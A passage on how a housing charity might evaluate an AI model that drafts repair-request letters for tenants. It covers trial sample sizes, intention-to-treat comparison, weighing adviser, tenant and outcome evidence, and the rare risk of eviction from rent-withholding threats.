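Before starting, the charity should write down one main outcome, such as whether the heating works after 30 days. If it expects 65% of tenants to have heating by then without the assistant and hopes for 75% with it, it needs about 330 tenants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it expects to lose contact with a fifth of them within the month, it must recruit about 410 in each. It should compare everyone assigned to each group, including tenants who never sent the letter. Counting only those who sent it would compare the more determined tenants in one group with all the tenants in the other.

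The four kinds of evidence will sometimes conflict, and averaging them into one score would hide the reason. If the program finds that a cited law doesn't exist but the landlord repairs the boiler anyway, the charity should still correct the citation, because the next landlord may have a lawyer. If the adviser approves a letter and the tenant rejects it because it mentions the dog, the tenant is right, and the assistant should have asked what the landlord doesn't know. If the tenant rejects a letter because it doesn't threaten to stop paying rent, the charity should follow the adviser's view of the legal risk.

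Suppose the adviser and the tenants both approve of the letters, but no more boilers get repaired than in the other group. The charity should first check whether tenants sent them. If they did, landlords may be ignoring good letters. Better wording probably wouldn't get the heating back in that case, so the assistant should help tenants with the next step, such as a complaint to the council.

The hardest case is when outcomes improve but the adviser is worried. Suppose letters that threaten to withhold rent get boilers repaired sooner, but one tenant in 500 later loses their home because of them. In a trial with 330 tenants using the assistant, there would be about a 52% chance that nobody lost their home this way, even if the trial ran long enough for such losses to show up. Finding no losses after a month would therefore be no reason to overrule the adviser, and the charity should remove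 the threats.

Even with perfect data, the charity would have to decide how to weigh a quick repair against the risk that the landlord then refuses to renew the lease. A family with a new baby might accept that risk to get the heating back by Friday, while a tenant whose children have just settled at school might prefer to wait another week in one warm room.
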